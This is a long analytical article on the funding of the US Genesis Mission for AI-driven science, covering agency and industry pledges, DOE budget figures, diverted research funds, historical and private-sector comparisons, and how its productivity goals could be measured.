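Kratsios announced the federal commitment on 22 July 2026 and described it to a House committee the same day, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. More than 15 agencies are to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The White House statement describes 18 of the mission's challenges and names the agencies working on each, but it gives no dollar figure for any challenge or agency. It also omits the years covered and how the agencies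 valued non-cash contributions.

Many of the contributions it describes are things agencies already have. NASA and DOE will apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes, spacecraft and satellites. The Department of Veterans Affairs will provide health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program for analysis on DOE's supercomputers. The Interior Department will connect its "ongoing data collection efforts" on minerals, water and wildlife. These contributions could be very useful to researchers, in some cases more useful than another grant. But if the $5 billion includes money that agencies had already spent on existing data, the amount of new money is smaller.

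The timing also suggests that much of the cash is not new. NASA announced on 22 July that it was joining the mission (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*). The fiscal year had ten weeks left, and Congress had settled the 2026 budget months earlier. Any cash NASA promised that day had to come from money it already had or from future budgets that Congress had not approved. The same applies to the other agencies that joined that summer.

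The White House did not say whether the $5 billion total includes DOE's own spending. It would be natural to include that spending, since DOE appears in most of the 18 challenges and its July selections were part of the same announcement. If it is included, the $5 billion already covers the several hundred million dollars in DOE awards.

### The companies' $2.5 billion

The industry figure of $2.5 billion is even harder to break down. Companies can contribute in several ways, including through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 member organisations in July to about 70 in November. Its members also include universities and philanthropies, so dividing $2.5 billion by 70 would not give a typical company's contribution. The July White House statement gave no industry total and promised more announcements about companies, philanthropies and foreign partners.

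Nvidia's share, spread over five years, shows why a single total is misleading. On average, it provides only a fifth as much each year as the same sum delivered in one year. Prices for computing and model use have also been falling quickly, so a fixed number of tokens may be worth much less by the time a laboratory uses them. If a company has instead promised a fixed dollar value at prevailing prices, the laboratory would get more tokens as prices fall. The total does not distinguish between these two kinds of promise.

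DOE also pays companies. They lead 19 of the July projects and are partners in many others, and DOE buys hardware from some of the firms that have promised support. A company could donate computing credits to the mission while receiving an award from it. Industry's net contribution is therefore smaller than $2.5 billion, but the difference depends on contracts that DOE and the companies have not published in full. Projects that win awards also get access to the donated models and software, so a research team may benefit from both federal cash and company credits.

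### Gil's case for more money

Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that a lack of funding keeps the mission from having as much impact as it should. He said partnerships help with this, but that a decade-long programme can't reach its intended size unless Congress adopts it as its own. He has spent months giving congressional committees details, demonstrations and technical help.

The structure of the awards supports part of his argument. Most of the first-year projects are Phase I, and their nine months of funding will run out in 2027. The Department of Energy plans to let those teams apply for Phase II money and to hold a second competition for both sizes of award in fiscal 2027. If only a tenth of the roughly 284 Phase I teams won Phase II awards, and those awards matched the average size of October's, they would cost about $370 million over three years. A flat budget could cover some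 of that, but the department would have to take the rest from other programmes or end promising projects early.

The record number of applications is weaker evidence. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it pointed to "even greater opportunities for future investment", and it does show that DOE could find more teams to fund. But scientists apply to most large new funding programs, especially when other research budgets are under threat, and the Phase I teams have not yet had time to show whether AI makes their work much faster. Their results in 2027 will be a better guide to how much the mission could achieve with a larger budget.

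## How much is new, and how large it is

About half of the money DOE awarded in the Genesis Mission's first year, and possibly more, came from existing research budgets. The president's 2027 request would add little to DOE's total science spending.

### The 2027 request as a whole

As Under Secretary for Science, Gil oversees five offices. The House Science Committee lists their budgets, in millions of dollars:

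| Office | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,250.0 | 7,138.8 | −1,111.2 |
| AI and quantum | 0 | 1,200.0 | +1,200.0 |
| Fusion | 0 | 10.0 | +10.0 |
| Strategy and technology roadmaps | 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Technology commercialisation | 13.0 | 26.6 | +13.6 |
| Total | 8,263.0 | 8,378.4 | +115.4 |

The committee puts the increase at $116 million. That is 1.4%, so inflation above that rate would make it a cut in real terms.

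Even this small increase depends on $1.2 billion in unspent hydrogen funds, which DOE could spend only once. That money sits outside DOE's headline budget (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Without it, the five offices would lose about $1.08 billion. The hydrogen money would be new to science, but the Office of Science would start the next budget round from a lower level.

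Two programmes would account for three-quarters of the Office of Science cut. Biological and Environmental Research would lose $458 million, more than half its budget, and Basic Energy Sciences, which covers materials and chemistry, would lose $382 million. The computing programme would lose only $12 million, or 1%. The request therefore moves money between offices and also favours computing over other sciences within the Office of Science.

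Congress is unlikely to agree to the proposed cut. It rejected a similar 14% cut for 2026, and the House committee's bill for 2027 would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $275 million more than in 2026.

### Three figures for one office

Sources put the Office of Science's current budget at $8.24 billion, $8.25 billion or $8.4 billion. The $8.24 billion figure is for 2025. The regular 2026 appropriation is $8.25 billion, and the programme lines in the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* add up to the same amount.

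The $8.4 billion figure probably includes $150 million from the 2021 infrastructure law. DOE notes that its 2026 total excludes a supplement from that law, and the House Science Committee's figure for Basic Energy Sciences is exactly $150 million higher than DOE's. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, also seems to start from $8.4 billion, since it calls a request for $10 billion an increase of $1.6 billion.

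Including the extra $150 million in the 2026 total turns the request for the five offices from an increase of $115 million into a cut of about $35 million. It also reduces the House committee's increase for the Office of Science from $275 million to $125 million. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office comes from the same infrastructure law.

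### Where the first year's money came from

The 2026 budget is a better measure of new money than the 2027 request because Congress passed it. The Office of Science's regular appropriation rose by only $10 million that year. The 2025 tax law also provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for DOE's nuclear security branch, the latter according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science-policy think tank in Washington. Together, the three sums make $275 million in new money.

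DOE's awards came to roughly $570 million, made up of the $320 million announced in December 2025 and the more than $250 million for research teams that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in July. Even if DOE spent all the new money on Genesis, about $295 million had to come from elsewhere. That gap would be smaller if part of the $320 million fell in later years, or if DOE used the infrastructure supplement for the mission.

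IFP reaches the same conclusion, reporting that most of the funding comes from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already supporting, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds.

Much of the science is not new either. IFP found that the 26 original challenges draw largely on existing projects at the national laboratories. The Biden administration had also proposed an AI programme for DOE, called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, but it never got past the planning stage. Genesis has gone further by making awards and bringing in other agencies.

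Those agencies may have less to contribute in 2027. On the day the White House announced their $5 billion commitment, Kratsios said overall federal research funding was set to fall the next year, Kovac reported. House appropriators backed cuts of 20% for the National Science Foundation and 17% for NASA's science programmes. The Senate's draft bills would give both modest increases, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

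### Did other research pay for it?

The most specific complaint comes from nuclear physicists. In spring 2026 the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics wrote to the congressional subcommittee that funds DOE, and posted the letter as a petition titled *Support for research in nuclear physics*. They wrote that researchers had recently learned that they should expect cuts of a third to most of the field's research budgets. Congress had just given nuclear physics $866 million, its largest budget ever. The leaders warned that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

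They suspected two causes. One was how DOE interpreted an instruction from Congress to prioritise running the field's large facilities. The other was that Genesis had no dedicated appropriation, so DOE had to find the money in existing programmes.

DOE's budget table suggests that construction spending was a further cause. The nuclear physics budget rose by $40.5 million in 2026, but funding to build the Electron-Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator in New York State, rose by $45 million. This left $4.5 million less for research and operations combined than the year before, despite the record total.

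The Biophysical Society's newsletter *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) says that DOE will redirect about 10% of existing research budgets across the Office of Science to Genesis, though some of the money may return to researchers as awards. It does not give a source for the figure.

The 10% could plausibly refer to the office's research spending, but it can't refer to the whole budget, because 10% of that would be $840 million, more than DOE has awarded. Research takes 35% of DOE's particle physics budget and 23% of its nuclear physics budget, according to Rameika's (2026) slides, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*. If research takes about a third of the office's money, 10% of that research money would be $280 million, close to the $293 million DOE advertised for Genesis teams. But a 10% contribution would explain less than a third of the cut the nuclear physicists feared, so facilities and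 construction would have to account for most of the cut.

Gil disputed the reports of diverted research funds in his November interview with Zhang. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. If DOE takes $1 million from nuclear physics grants and awards it to a team using AI to analyse nuclear collisions, the money has stayed in nuclear physics, but a group that studies the same collisions without AI has lost its grant.

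Existing programmes very probably paid for part of the mission, but the budget documents can't settle the dispute because they don't show how much each field paid. DOE's table combines nuclear physics research and operations in one line, and Rameika's slides separate the two but list no deduction for Genesis. To settle the dispute, DOE would have to publish what each programme contributed and how much its researchers got back.

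### Beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2009 Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five years and that of the Apollo Moon programme at $98 billion over 14 years, both in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008.

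A generous estimate of Genesis's funding for 2026 is $770 million, which includes DOE's $570 million in awards and the $200 million that the Defense Department said it was on track to commit from that year's budget. This excludes companies' in-kind contributions and money that depends on future budgets.

| Programme | Total, 2026 dollars | Average per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $33 billion | About $6.6 billion | 0.4% in the peak year |
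| Apollo | About $147 billion | About $10.5 billion | 0.4% in the peak year |
| Genesis Mission | Not yet known | About $0.77 billion in 2026 | About 0.002% in 2026 |

In a typical year the Manhattan Project spent nearly nine times as much as Genesis did in 2026, and Apollo nearly 14 times as much. The gap is wider as a share of GDP. US GDP is now around $32 trillion, so a programme that took the same share as either project did at its peak would cost about $128 billion a year. The GDP comparison is somewhat unfair to Genesis, because it compares Genesis's first year with the peak years of two programmes that also started small. But ten years at the 2026 rate would cost $7.7 billion, less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's total.

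IFP also objects to the comparison, because the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis started with 26. It recommends that DOE choose a handful of the 26, partly so that each gets enough money and attention. This would be politically difficult, since the laboratories specialise in different fields and members of Congress tend to defend those in their own states.

### Beside private AI spending

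Private companies already had much larger AI computers in 2025 than the mission has now. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis that year. Most were H100s, which reach about 2 petaflops each with 8-bit numbers, so the site's theoretical maximum was around 400 exaflops. Lux reaches a twentieth of that at the same precision. Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 of its own AI chips for the AI company Anthropic by October 2025.

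Solstice, which would use 100,000 Vera Rubin chips, should have several times the computing power of the 2025 version of Colossus, because those chips are much faster than H100s. But AI companies are buying the same new chips.

The gap in spending is larger still. In early 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The midpoints add up to $505 billion, or about $1.4 billion a day. The whole one-year request for the AI and quantum office, $1.2 billion, is less than one day of that spending. Some of the companies' money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but even if only half were for AI, the request would equal less than two days of their AI spending.

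DOE therefore can't expect to compete with these companies on the amount of AI computing it owns. IFP suggests the department consider coordinating research and taking on early risks instead of trying to lead alone. It thinks the government has advantages in basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid.

### What the ratios leave out

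Supporters can reply that Genesis doesn't need to spend as much because it builds on facilities and data the government has already paid for. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, made this argument in the White House's July announcement. He said the country had invested "for generations" in NASA's data, missions and expertise, and that Genesis could use them to speed up science.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory, started the public archive of protein structures that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, the model behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. A company could buy more computers than DOE, but it could not have reproduced the archive quickly. DOE also operates 28 facilities for outside scientists, including X-ray sources and particle accelerators, which can produce new data for AI models.

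Most of the Office of Science's $8.25 billion would exist without Genesis. Counting all of it would make the mission larger than an average year of the Manhattan Project and nearly 80% the size of an average year of Apollo, but that total measures the resources available to the mission rather than new investment.

The argument also depends on continued funding for those facilities and the scientists who use them. IFP warns DOE against putting all its money into Genesis, because some fields lack the data or instruments needed for AI. The Energy Sciences Coalition's top priority for 2028 is research in the physical sciences and other core fields. Of the extra $1.6 billion it wants, $600 million would go to a group of national missions that includes Genesis, and $400 million to basic research. The coalition's members would receive much of this money, so its request is not a neutral estimate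 of what science needs.

### Can anyone measure a doubling?

Research productivity would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to double in ten years. Checking whether it does requires measures of research output and inputs, and a starting level for each. DOE named none of these at the launch and appears not to have done so since.

The choice of measure matters because AI could easily double the number of scientific papers without doubling the number of useful discoveries. AAU, an association of research universities, interprets the goal as halving the time from a discovery to a new product on the market. The public would be more likely to notice this, but it is slow to measure. If a discovery now takes 20 years to reach the market, one made at the mission's launch in 2025 would take until 2035 even if DOE met the goal, and later discoveries would reach the market too late to count.

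In June, Gil also listed AI models designed for science among the outcomes by which to judge the mission, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). DOE can easily count such models, but a model raises productivity only if scientists use it to get results sooner or at lower cost.

Some individual challenges have targets that are easier to measure. The nuclear energy challenge aims to deliver reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The electricity grid challenge aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. If each target had a published baseline, outsiders could check the results without first agreeing on how to measure the productivity of all American science.

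An evaluation of the Genesis Mission would have to separate its effect from that of AI in general, since scientists without Genesis funding also use new models. DOE could compare the teams it selected with applicants that narrowly missed selection. The two groups should be fairly similar, so a large difference in their later results would be good evidence that the funding helped. The record number of applications should make this comparison easier.

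The mission's first annual report could have provided a baseline, but only the fact sheet seems to be public. IFP wants Congress to use its appropriations reports to request regular updates on specific targets, which would let lawmakers judge the mission before they increase its budget.
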